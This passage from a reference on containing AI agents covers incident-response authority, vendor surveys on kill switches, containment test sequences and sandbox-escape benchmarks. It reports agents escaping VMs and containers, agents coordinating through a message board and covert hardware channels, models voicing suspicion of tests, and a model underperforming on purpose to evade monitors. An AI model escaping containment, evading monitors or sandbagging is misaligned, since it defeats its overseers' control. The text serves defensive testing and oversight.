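| Pause the agent | Any finance clerk, or anyone on call |
| Revoke its credentials and cut its network access | The security engineer on call, without asking a manager |
| Tell suppliers, the bank or a regulator | The head of finance or a named deputy |
| Restart the agent | The owner and the head of security together |

### One response by security and AI staff

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue after separate agents had begun to cooperate. A researcher who studies model behaviour might have been more worried by this cooperation. OpenAI now says that recognising such behaviour can take expertise from several teams.

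OpenAI's technical report describes an addition to the company's incident response plan. OpenAI is writing a list of triggers that require staff to escalate, with a set response for each level of severity. The triggers include attempts to get round a boundary or another company's security controls, and unauthorised coordination between agents or runs. Employee reports and alerts from automated monitors will go through the same protocol. OpenAI will specify which teams must join a response, and who may pause work, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart.

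These triggers would have required an internal team to escalate the message board it saw in May, even if nobody on the team had found it alarming. They describe what an agent did, which is easier to judge in the middle of the night than whether the agent seems dangerous.

OpenAI presents much of this as work still to do, and it has not published the severity scale. Improving the rules also didn't guarantee a better response, as one run in September continued for hours despite the 30-minute rule. Records of what responders did are therefore better evidence of an organisation's ability to respond than its plan is.

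Someone outside the response team should check the incident records. At OpenAI, an internal group of safety leaders assesses safeguards and advises management. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's safety and security practices. A smaller company could ask a director with no stake in the AI project to read the record of every serious incident.

### Patches, exceptions and dismissed warnings

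Average patching time is less useful than the age of the oldest missing patch on any machine or service that agents can reach, because an average can hide a few unpatched machines. If a company patches 98% of its 400 machines within a week, eight remain vulnerable, and an agent may need to exploit only one. Someone also needs the authority to disconnect a vulnerable machine when its patch has to wait.

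OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to search its research systems for flaws, including in settings and supporting services. The tools should find problems sooner, but the company will need enough engineers to fix them, because finding a flaw doesn't make the systems safer until it is fixed.

Reviews can fail when there are too many cases. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated tasks in which its models practise, faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged faulty environments for people to examine, but the reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the warnings, so some flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

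Suppose teams submit 50 training environments a week and reviewers can check 40. After ten weeks, 100 are waiting, and the reviewers are probably under pressure to approve them quickly. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt its review process. It found problems in over 10% of the environments in use, and those had to pass review again before returning to training. Anthropic is also tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning.

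Exceptions to network rules or permissions can pile up in the same way. A company can limit how many are open at once, so that a team at the limit has to close an old one before getting a new one. It can also have a second person re-examine a sample of dismissed warnings, preferably someone whose project doesn't depend on the outcome.

### Making time for repairs

In early April, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its newest model was a target for well-resourced attackers, the usual access controls and monitoring were no longer enough for its internal agents, and the company was adding infrastructure quickly. The security drive that followed took priority over other work, including research where necessary.

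Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. If each engineer spent two months on this, the total would be 25 engineer-years.

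Exit criteria protect repair work from being cut short when a product deadline approaches. They have to be specific enough for someone else to check, such as "no employee has permanent access to customer data without a recorded reason" rather than "improve access control". Anthropic's account doesn't list the criteria, so outsiders can't judge how demanding they were.

The effort nevertheless missed evaluations, particularly those that other organisations ran. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to Claude's break-ins. That fairly describes where the open connection was, but Anthropic had also chosen which systems the effort would cover. A team can meet every criterion for the systems on its list without securing one that nobody listed. Before assigning engineers, a company should therefore list every place its agents run, including other organisations' machines.

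Few companies can reassign 150 engineers, but most can set aside some time for repairs. The invoice agent's owner might reserve two days a month and have the right to postpone new features until the team has fixed serious faults.

### What suppliers must agree to

Under Anthropic's rules for outside testers, each prompt should also state which targets, actions and network connections are in scope. Anthropic wants testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. A claim can turn out to be false, as one did in July, and the model may then be unsure which of the systems around it are real.

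Anthropic has unusual bargaining power over these testers because it can refuse to give them the model. A company that buys an agent service from a large supplier has much less. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at the information company Wolters Kluwer, told American Banker that banks need contracts that require vendors to explain what a model does and to report incidents. She also said that banks should press vendors to provide kill switches, and that some contracts need to be completely rewritten.

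For the invoice agent, the contract should require the supplier to report incidents within a fixed number of hours and give notice before changing the model or a connector. It should also let the company read its own logs, stop the agent without the supplier's help, and retrieve its data when it leaves. These terms help only if each side knows whom to call. In Kiteworks' *Data Security and Compliance Risk Forecast Report* (2025), 87% of respondents had no joint incident plan with their vendors, and 89% had never practised a response with partners.

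### How many organisations can stop an agent

Kiteworks, which sells software for controlling sensitive data, repeated its research in the *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026). ISACA (2026), a professional association for auditors and security staff, asked how quickly organisations could halt an AI system. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) surveyed American bankers. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) gives further results from the survey that covered retirement.

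| Survey | Who answered | Who paid, and what it sells | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiteworks, late 2025 | 225 security, IT, compliance and risk leaders | Kiteworks: data controls | 63% could not enforce limits on an agent's purpose, 60% could not quickly terminate a misbehaving agent, and 55% could not isolate AI from the wider network |
| Kiteworks, spring 2026 | 459 security, compliance and technology professionals | Kiteworks: data controls | 26% enforced purpose limits; 30% or 21% had a kill switch, depending on the page |
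| ISACA, early 2026 | More than 3,400 audit, security, privacy and technology professionals | ISACA: training and AI credentials | 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system, 32% said within an hour and 7% said longer |
| Cloud Security Alliance, January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | Token Security: tools that find and manage agents | 82% had discovered unknown agents and 65% had had an agent incident in the past year |
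| Cloud Security Alliance, autumn 2025 | 445 IT and security professionals | Zenity: agent security and governance | 53% had had agents exceed their permissions and 47% had had an agent incident |
| Wolters Kluwer, April 2026 | 230 US banking professionals | Wolters Kluwer: compliance products | 38% were least prepared to report AI failures to regulators, and 34% were least prepared on kill switches |

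The first Kiteworks survey suggests that more companies could monitor AI agents than stop them. It found that 59% had people reviewing AI actions and 58% had continuous monitoring, but only 40% had a kill switch. Kiteworks thinks this is because companies can add logging without redesigning their systems, and because logging satisfies auditors. That is plausible, but the later survey gives much weaker support for the gap. In that survey, 30% had human review and 31% had behavioural monitoring, about the same as the higher of its two figures for kill switches.

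The results probably differ because the questions and respondents changed, since companies are unlikely to have abandoned half their monitoring within about six months. For example, the second survey asked about human review specifically for high-risk actions, and half its respondents were in the EU or UK. Kiteworks presents the change as a widening gap in containment, but the two surveys can't establish that.

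Kiteworks defined a kill switch as a formal, documented ability to terminate an agent on demand. Its count would therefore include companies that had never tested their procedure, but omit those that could stop their agents and had never written down how. Among organisations with AI in production, 23% had never tested their ability to terminate an agent.

ISACA's results mainly show that people don't know how long a halt would take, not that it would be slow. Of the respondents who gave a time, 82% said an hour or less. In the European part of the poll, with 681 respondents, 59% didn't know and 21% said within half an hour. ISACA (2026) took this to suggest that most organisations could leave a compromised system running for more than half an hour. But an auditor may not know what the operations team can do, and that matters much less than if the person on call doesn't know.

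ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), which gives the full results, found that 39% of respondents didn't know whether their organisation had a documented way to shut down or override AI. The earlier release reported that 20% didn't know who would be responsible if AI caused serious harm. These questions covered AI systems in general, so they don't measure how well organisations can stop agents.

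### What sponsors and self-report do to the figures

A survey asked 230 respondents in which area their bank was least prepared. About 79 (34%) chose kill switches and 87 chose regulatory reporting, which together make up 72%. These answers don't show how many banks lack either one, because respondents had to choose an area even if their bank was well prepared, and could choose only one even if it had no preparations at all. They therefore don't support American Banker's headline that 72% of banks "lack" kill switches and failure reporting, or the Wolters Kluwer (2026) press release, which describes the 34% as saying that kill-switch protocols were not in place.

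Token Security paid for the alliance's January survey and helped write the questions. The press release presents it as a contradiction that 82% of respondents had discovered unknown agents while 68% were confident in their visibility. At least half of all respondents must be in both groups, but a company that searches regularly will find agents it didn't know about, and may have good reason to be confident as a result. The survey can't distinguish such a company from one that found an agent by accident.

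The same release reports that only 11% automatically block an agent that exceeds its scope. Another 38% require a person to approve the action, which can also prevent harm if approval comes before the agent acts. Only the 24% who require just a log entry have clearly chosen not to stop the action.

The alliance's two surveys also give quite different incident rates, 65% in January and 47% the previous autumn. With random samples of this size, each figure could be off by about five points either way, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The surveys had different sponsors, questionnaires and dates. Zenity, which paid for the autumn survey and helped write it, has a clear interest in how people read the results. Its chief executive said agents exceeding their permissions was "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", apparently because only 8% of respondents said it never happened.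 The survey's own figure for organisations where it had happened was 53%.

A sponsor mainly influences which questions the survey asks and which answers reach the headline, though this doesn't make the answers false. The alliance's own analysts processed the data, and Kiteworks openly discusses an inconsistency in its own figures: 33% of respondents sent AI access logs to a central system, but only 29% said they produced such logs. Kiteworks' security chief does, however, use the 2025 figures in TechInformed to argue for controls at the point where agents access data, the kind of product his company sells. A third sponsored survey from the alliance, for Strata Identity, fits the pattern, leading with the 84% who doubted they could pass an audit of their agents' behaviour or access, according to Cloud Security Alliance (2026).

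Self-reporting adds errors in both directions. Respondents may claim controls that exist only in a policy, or be unaware of controls that another team runs. In the second Kiteworks survey, 49% of respondents couldn't name their organisation's central logging system without asking a colleague. None of these surveys reports inspecting a control or timing how long it takes to stop an agent. They are reasonable evidence that many organisations can't readily show they could stop an agent, but weak evidence of how many could.

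### Published models of autonomy and maturity

Reavis, the Cloud Security Alliance's chief executive, proposed six levels of autonomy for agents, modelled on the levels carmakers use for automated driving. *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) suggests that greater autonomy should require approval from more senior people.

| Level | What the system may do | Who might approve it |
|---|---|---|
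| 0 | Give information, while people take every action | Not specified |
| 1 | Act once a person has approved the action | The business owner |
| 2 | Carry out a plan that a person has approved | A manager and the security team |
| 3 | Decide within set boundaries and refer other cases to a person | A formal review board |
| 4 | Act across a broad area while people watch for problems | Executives who accept the risk in writing |
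| 5 | Set its own goals | Nobody, because Reavis considers it unsuitable for companies today |

The invoice agent would be at Level 3, since it pays small invoices itself and refers larger ones to a person. Reavis also suggests that a system could drop to a lower level when something looks wrong. The invoice agent might then need approval for every payment until somebody has investigated.

A lower level isn't necessarily safer. Level 1 depends on people reading each request carefully, which most testers in Anthropic's experiment failed to do. A Level 3 agent with narrow limits enforced by software may pose less risk than a Level 1 agent with broad access and a tired reviewer. Reavis similarly says that Level 3 can be quite safe with narrow, well-enforced boundaries, and that risk also depends on what the agent can do.

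Unlike these levels, which describe a system, maturity describes the organisation that runs it. When Reavis wrote, the alliance was developing a separate maturity model for AI security. According to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026), it already had a catalogue of 243 control objectives and an assurance scheme, STAR for AI, whose levels start with self-assessment. The CSAI Foundation, which the alliance launched, is taking over the Agentic Trust Framework. This governance model applies "zero trust" to agents, which means that a system checks every request, wherever it comes from.

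Kiteworks measures maturity by counting controls. Its data security score covers 11 yes-or-no controls, of which the average organisation had 4.3. Six to eight controls put an organisation in the third of four tiers, called "Established". A company could reach that tier with eight general controls and none of the three specific to AI: leak prevention for AI tools, central AI access logs and a kill switch. A separate score for 19 AI governance capabilities would show the weakness, and Kiteworks multiplies the two scores so that a high one can't fully make up for a low one. But because both scores are counts, an untested kill switch still scores the same as one that staff rehearse every month.

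### A four-level ladder based on evidence

Reavis asks what evidence would show that a system operates at its claimed level of autonomy. The ladder below applies the same question to organisations. It is this reference's synthesis, not a published standard. An organisation reaches a level only if it can produce all the evidence for that level and every level below it.

| Level | What the organisation can do | Evidence an assessor can inspect |
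|---|---|---|
| 1. Known | Say which agents it runs, who owns them and what they can access | A register that names a current employee as each agent's owner. The assessor picks 20 agent credentials from the login system and traces each to a single agent in the register |
| 2. Limited | Enforce limits outside the model and maintain them | A forbidden request that a control refuses while the assessor watches, patch dates for everything agents can reach, and a list of exceptions with none past its end date |
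| 3. Stoppable | Detect and stop misuse at any hour | Timed records of recent alerts and of an unannounced drill outside office hours, written authority for everyone on call, and the record of an exercise with each critical supplier |
| 4. Correcting | Find its own failures and put repairs ahead of other work | Reports from testers who did not build the controls, proof that repairs passed a new test, second reviews of dismissed warnings, and records of projects that waited until teams met their exit criteria |

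Policies don't appear in the evidence column because an organisation can write one without changing what it does. The assessor should choose the samples, since a company that chose which 20 credentials to show would probably pick well-managed ones. Much of the evidence goes out of date, so a new model or connector should prompt fresh checks at Levels 2 and 3, even if the last assessment was only a month earlier.

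An organisation may be at different levels for different groups of agents. In June, OpenAI's research environment had monitoring and on-call staff, both of which belong to Level 3. But it would have failed Level 1, because many agents shared one credential for the package store and an assessor could not have traced that credential to a single agent. Anthropic could probably have shown some Level 4 evidence for its own systems by early summer, including teams that had met their exit criteria. In the outside firm's test environment, however, a forbidden connection to the internet would have succeeded, so that environment would have failed Level 2.

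The register comes first on the ladder because a company can stop only the agents it has listed, however good its drills are. No data yet show that organisations at higher levels have fewer incidents, and they might report more because they look harder for them.

### What a small organisation can buy

In the two Kiteworks survey samples, 97% and 92% of respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, so the results are weak evidence about a firm of 12. A small firm might reach Level 1 in an afternoon, because it may run only two or three agents, its director probably knows what each one is for, and everyone knows who has authority.

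Round-the-clock monitoring is much harder. There are 168 hours in a week, so one person awake at all times requires 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, before holidays or illness. A supplier can spread that cost across many customers. It can also run the sandbox and patch it more reliably than a firm with no security engineer. But the firm keeps part of every duty:

| Duty | What a supplier can do | What the firm keeps |
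|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Enforce them | Decide what the agent may read, change and send |
| Isolation and patching | Run and maintain the sandbox | Patch its own computers and the systems the agent connects to |
| Monitoring | Watch for alerts day and night | Explain what normal work looks like, and answer the phone |
| Stopping | End the session and cut off the model | Authorise the stop in advance, and revoke access to its bank and mailbox |
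| After an incident | Provide logs and report its own failures | Inform its customers and any regulator, and put mistakes right |
| Assurance | Provide independent test reports on its product | Check its own settings, and read what the reports left out |

A supplier might not recognise a wrong payment if the amount looks ordinary and only the firm's bookkeeper knows that the work never happened. It may also hesitate to stop a paying customer's agent on an uncertain alert. The firm should therefore give the supplier written permission to pause the agent before calling, and keep its own way of blocking payments at the bank.

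With such a service, a small firm can realistically reach Level 3 for an agent with a narrow job. Level 4 is harder because the supplier's test reports cover the product but not the firm's settings, connectors or permissions. A supplier's self-assessment through a scheme such as STAR for AI can help the firm compare suppliers, but no independent assessor has checked it. The firm might pay an outside specialist to check its settings once a year, or choose an agent with so little access that few settings need checking.

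Buying a service also makes the firm dependent on it. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 21% of bankers named the lack of an exit strategy as the structural dependency posing the greatest risk to their AI operations. If a provider halts its service for every customer, even for good reason, a firm whose staff have forgotten how to pay invoices without the agent can't pay its suppliers. Paying invoices by hand for one day each quarter would show whether staff still know how.

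## Testing whether containment holds

One attempt to load a web page from inside the sandbox would have revealed the open internet connection in Anthropic's hacking exercises. Some containment tests are this quick, and any organisation can run them. Others need a capable model, close supervision and a second sandbox.

### The order of the tests

After its incidents, Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its rules for outside testers now require several checks before an evaluation begins. Anthropic wrote these rules for hacking tests, but the checks suit any agent that runs code. The checks that take the least effort should come first, partly for safety, since nobody should ask a model to try to escape a sandbox that may have an open internet connection.

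The coding agent that fixes bugs from a VM, with six permitted connections once the company has blocked the cloud control system, might go through these tests:

| Test | What the tester does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Configuration, before every run | A script compares the VM's settings, shared folders, credentials and firewall rules with the approved version | No differences |
| 2. Connections, before every run | A script inside the VM tries forbidden destinations, then the six permitted ones | Every forbidden attempt fails and appears in the log, and every permitted one works |
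| 3. Solvable tasks | An engineer fixes a sample bug with only the agent's tools and access | The fix works |
| 4. Supervised escape attempt | A model looks for a way out of the VM, which runs inside a second sandbox | The model finds none, or staff repair what it finds and repeat the test |
| 5. Alarm and halt | A script makes a harmless forbidden request at an unannounced time | The alert arrives and the agent stops within the set limits |
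| 6. Changes | Staff repeat the affected tests after a new model, connector, package or network rule | A dated result for the current version |

The second test is necessary because a connection can be open even when the settings file is correct. For example, a correct firewall rule may be applied to the wrong network. The script has to run inside the sandbox with the agent's own credentials, and it should also try to make each reachable service contact a machine that the tester controls. OpenAI's block on direct connections would have passed a simpler test in July, while its agents were getting out through the package store.

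Permitted connections have to work because an agent may look for a replacement when one breaks. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions*, describes an internal research model that wrote its own network code and kept trying to reach the internet after its approved connection failed.

Impossible tasks create the same pressure. Anthropic therefore asks evaluators to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle. In everyday work nobody can check every task in advance, so the agent needs an easy way to report that it is stuck. The tester can include one impossible task to see whether the agent uses that option.

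Anthropic wants evaluators to run the supervised escape attempt with the model they are about to test. The model first analyses the sandbox's configuration, then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, and the environment has no internet access. Anthropic advises doing this at length before the evaluation, because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs, each giving the model another chance to find a weakness. The second sandbox should use different isolation software from the first where possible, because otherwise one flaw could open both.

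The fifth test has to cover the whole path from the forbidden request to the stopped agent. Separate tests of the alarm and the halt might have missed the fault that prevented OpenAI's automatic shutdown in September. An automated version of the test can run every week between full drills. A company with OpenAI's 35-second limit would check that the model produces no output after the 35th second.

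Scripts can repeat the first two tests before every run with almost no effort. Escape attempts take more effort, so most organisations would repeat them only when the model or the design changes. OpenAI is building automation that would let its models continuously test the company's boundaries against simulated attacks, which suits a company whose research environments change every day.

### SandboxEscapeBench

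*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, March 2026) presents a benchmark of how well models can break out of containers. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and AISI, put a known weakness into each of 18 containers and told models to get out and read a file on the other side. They placed each container inside a VM with no known flaws and put the file in the VM, so a model that reached it was still inside a sandbox.

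The tasks cover three layers. Four tasks involve the software that manages groups of containers, eight involve the software and settings used to run a single container, and six involve the kernel. An expert rated their difficulty from one to five, and two others checked the ratings. The researchers wrote a working solution for each task to prove it was solvable. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

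| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% |

The largest models did well on the two easiest levels, which mostly involve careless settings that an expert could exploit in under half an hour. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at the middle level and in none at the two hardest. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

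These scores were out of date within two months, after the researchers tested newer models with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview made five attempts at each of 18 tasks, solving every task at least once and succeeding in 76 of the 90 attempts (about 84%). In all 14 failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding, which the researchers attribute to the model's own attacks.

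Marchand and colleagues compare Mythos Preview's 100% with 56% for Opus 4.5, released less than five months earlier. The 56% appears to be the share of tasks solved at least once (10 of 18), while the 49% in the table is the share of attempts that succeeded. The larger budget may also explain part of the improvement. Even so, the public tasks are now too easy to rank the strongest models. The researchers also keep a private set.

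The researchers planted every weakness in the benchmark, so Mythos Preview's 84% score measures its ability to find and use a weakness that is there, not the share of companies' containers it would escape from. A particular company's container may have none of the 18 planted weaknesses. It may also have a flaw that nobody has discovered, which the benchmark leaves out by design. The models also faced no monitoring, which might have stopped them partway in a real company.

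During development, models also found four unintended ways out, two of which relied on default credentials left in the outer VM, the second sandbox. Since even researchers building a test of sandbox escapes left this gap, anyone who copies their nested design should run the first two tests on the outer layer as well.

A model can score poorly because it is unwilling or unable to do the task. GPT-5.2 did much worse than the older GPT-5, and in 92% of its failures it stopped before using up its budget. The researchers couldn't identify the cause of the decline. But a defender who took GPT-5.2's 27% score as the limit of its ability might be relying partly on its reluctance, which a different prompt could change.

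### Attacks on systems without planted flaws

The Trail of Bits test of GPT-5.6-Cyber comes closer to a real deployment. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) reports that the model escaped three times from the kind of VM he would normally choose as a sandbox, running on his own Linux machine. The first time, it used recently disclosed flaws. After he installed every update, it used public flaws that the updates did not yet fix. He then rebuilt the VM software from the latest source code, and the model found several zero-days.

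The model worked for hours with very little help; Dinaburg mainly restarted the machine when it froze. One tester with one computer can't establish how often such escapes succeed, but the result shows that an up-to-date VM can't be assumed to hold a model of this kind. Patching, which most companies would try first, made the escape harder but didn't prevent it.

OpenAI ran a far larger test after the September incident. According to DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026), teams of OpenAI's most capable agents used hundreds of billions of tokens to attack the company's training infrastructure. Their goals were to reach the live internet, cross internal boundaries and pass messages between isolated environments.

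The agents found vulnerabilities in almost every remaining service that gave the training environment limited internet access. In several experiments they combined flaws to escape lightweight VMs and run code on the host. They also passed information between VMs that shared no network or writable files, through small effects on shared hardware. Lampson described such covert channels in 1973. Most of the channels were slow and would be hard to exploit, but they weaken any assurance that separate agents can't cooperate.

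OpenAI patched software, tightened network restrictions and added monitoring. It also worked with the maintainers of Kata Containers, gVisor and Docker's underlying software on flaws in their products, which also helps other organisations that use them. OpenAI says its research settings differ from those in which customers use its released models. The agents were explicitly told to attack, and some had source code and technical documents, so the results show what they could do with a good deal of help. But an agent inside a company's network might find such documents itself. If nearly every service that OpenAI's agents examined had a flaw, it seems prudent to assume that an unexamined service has one too.

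A second team can help estimate how many flaws remain after the known ones are repaired. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and another, working separately, finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team has found half of the flaws the first team found, so its 15 are probably about half of all the flaws, and the total is roughly 30. Together the teams have found 25 different flaws, so about five remain undiscovered.

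This estimate tends to be too low, because flaws that are hard for one team to find are usually hard for the other. The bias could be large if both teams use the same model. In November, OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, an outside security firm, would work alongside its staff, using its models to attack its defences. The researchers bring different expertise, but they could miss the same flaws the models miss. Tests with another company's model would help reduce the bias.

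Penetration tests, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission, can find simple faults. In the two agent products that Eykholt and colleagues attacked in 2025, the containers could open connections to the outside. The company's monitoring raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address. The developers had assumed that cloud infrastructure that had safely run ordinary applications would also be safe for agents.

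One development team also believed that a user who asked the assistant to look at a bug had consented to everything it did next. But the bug report could contain instructions that the agent could read and the user couldn't see. In the other product, the model identified a piece of code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway.

The connection script would have found the open network in both products, and the alarm test would have exposed the monitoring gap. Most organisations should probably run those two tests before they pay for anything like OpenAI's campaign.

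### Ability to escape and inclination to try

An agent that is told to escape shows whether it can. To learn whether it would, a tester gives it an ordinary task and a temptation, as in the Siren tests. The two results combine roughly like this:

chance of an escape in one run = chance that the agent tries × chance that it succeeds if it tries

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's November results on how inclined its models are to reach outside a sandbox. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

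That is more than a twelvefold improvement on Mythos 5, but the risk of escape may have fallen by less. If the newer model's attempts were twice as likely to succeed, the risk would have fallen only about sixfold. The 3.1% also isn't a forecast for real deployments, because the testers deliberately weakened the sandbox.

Training can strengthen the inclination to escape. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own training environments that allowed cheating, and put the model through simulated versions of the summer's incidents. Another model generated the result of every tool call, so no real system was at risk. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. A company that trains or fine-tunes its own models should therefore repeat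 inclination tests after each round of training, even if the sandbox hasn't changed.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, argues that developers shouldn't take comfort, as they sometimes do, when an agent looks for a way out and fails. In his view, something has already gone badly wrong if a model knowingly searches for flaws to escape, and a smarter model will find them.

Counting blocked attempts as failures is also practical, because they are much more common than escapes. If a model tries to escape in 3.1% of scenarios, 100 independent scenarios will include at least one attempt about 96% of the time. Finding a rare successful escape could take tens of thousands of runs.

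An agent's low inclination to escape doesn't justify a weaker sandbox, because it offers little protection when someone else is directing the agent, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise. If an agent reads text from strangers, the tester should assume it will try to escape and focus on whether it would succeed.

### Models that suspect a test

Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI found that, in 96% of cases in one of its alignment tests, a pre-release version considered the possibility that it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in real use.

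Tests could greatly understate how often a model misbehaves when it does not suspect a test. If a model suspected a test in 96% of scenarios and behaved perfectly in all of them, it could misbehave in more than three-quarters of the remaining 4% and still have an overall misbehaviour rate of 3.1%. This is a worst case, not an estimate. The 96% and 3.1% figures come from different tests, and a model that considers the possibility of a test may not believe it or act on it.

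Testers can base scenarios on real tasks to make them more realistic, and can compare a model's behaviour with and without clues that it is in a test. They can also check the logs of ordinary use for the same behaviour. These methods may not work, since a model may conceal its suspicion that it is being tested.

Tests of ability have a similar weakness. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that Astra, when prompted, could deliberately underperform in ways that evaded monitors built to detect this. A failed escape attempt is therefore weaker evidence that containment holds than a successful one is that it doesn't. The connection script avoids this problem because a firewall treats a request the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

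### How much a clean result proves

Anthropic's July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Suppose a tester ran 1,000 independent tests of a system with that failure rate. The chance of seeing no failure at all would be

(1 − 1/23,500)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

So the tester would see no failures 96% of the time, even though the system would fail about once every two days at 10,000 runs a day. The tester would need about 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

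A series of tests with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for small p gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a series with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95%) | Failures a day that this allows in 10,000 runs |
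|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| 70,500 | 1 in 23,500 | 0.4 |

These bounds assume the tester notices every failure. If the monitor detects only half, each bound doubles. Anthropic's first search missed one of its four incidents.

They also assume that runs are independent, which real runs rarely are. Of Anthropic's six bad runs, four involved the same exercise and the same victim, so the review had found only three separate problems. Suppose a tester runs 20 tasks 50 times each and all 1,000 runs are clean. If the outcome depends entirely on the task, the tester has made only 20 independent observations, and the upper bound is about 14% instead of 0.3%. If the runs of each task are only moderately alike, with a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 93 independent ones and the bound is roughly 3%. Testing new tasks is therefore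 usually more informative than repeating old ones.

The choice of tasks can matter more than the number of runs. Fifty runs of Anthropic's misconfigured exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, would be more revealing than thousands of runs in which the agent has what it needs. Testers who want to find failures should include broken tools, missing files and impossible goals, and report those results separately, because an average over all runs would hide the failures.

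Persistent agents weaken the bounds further. OpenAI says its earlier models stopped at the limits of a sandbox, whereas its long-running model often kept trying. Suppose each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success. An agent that makes ten attempts in a short test will escape about 0.1% of the time, but one that makes 1,000 during a long task will escape about 9.5% of the time. A bound based on short tests with no escapes therefore doesn't apply to long tasks.

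The chance of escape per attempt is unlikely to stay constant, since an agent can learn from each failure. On SandboxEscapeBench, success rose steadily each time the token budget was multiplied, and Marchand and colleagues warn that finding no escapes at one budget doesn't rule out a vulnerability. Tests should therefore last as long as the real work and allow as many tokens. Agents can also share what they find. Once one of OpenAI's agents had posted a working escape route on the message board, the next agent's chance of getting out was no longer small, and nobody could have calculated that from isolated runs.

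The count of clean runs also starts again with each new model. Ten thousand clean runs with last year's model are weak evidence about this year's, which may be better at finding flaws or more likely to look for them. This is one reason to prefer controls whose strength doesn't depend on the model, such as a sandbox with no network connection. It also affects safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, because OpenAI and others want to use test results in them.

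### Assessors who work inside the company

A company that tests its own containment chooses what to test and what to publish. Outside evaluators have usually accessed a model through its API, so they could examine the model but not the sandboxes, permissions and monitoring around it. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, propose embedded assessments instead. Independent evaluators would work in the company's offices, much as regulators already inspect banks and nuclear plants on site. They would have much the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work.

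METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, when a staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. The monitoring missed calls to subagents entirely. Changing a single setting could also make it misclassify an agent's traffic, which would then probably go unmonitored. METR described this second fault as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is a good argument for giving evaluators internal access.

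The second, the investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, grew from two planned days to six, and the AI models that helped with the analysis cost about $400,000. Even so, the evaluators could not query the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly, and about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators instruct capable models to try to escape from the sandboxes a company actually uses. Evaluators could also test whether an agent that took over a supporting service could reach the internet, and measure how long an escape goes undetected. They should also ask why some agents have no sandbox, since Anthropic has reported that only some of its internal agents run in one.

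Under the proposal, evaluators would assess a company continuously, because its systems change too quickly for occasional visits to keep up. They would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive details but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would say whether the omissions affected their conclusions. A named senior employee would have to respond, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board.

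Companies may hesitate to allow assessments because evaluators may learn trade secrets, their notes could become evidence in court, and supporting them takes staff time. Company-managed laptops, escorts and a waiting period before evaluators join a competitor would help protect trade secrets. The legal risk is harder to remove. For example, a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A company that refuses all assessments avoids that legal risk, so voluntary assessments could put more open companies at a disadvantage.

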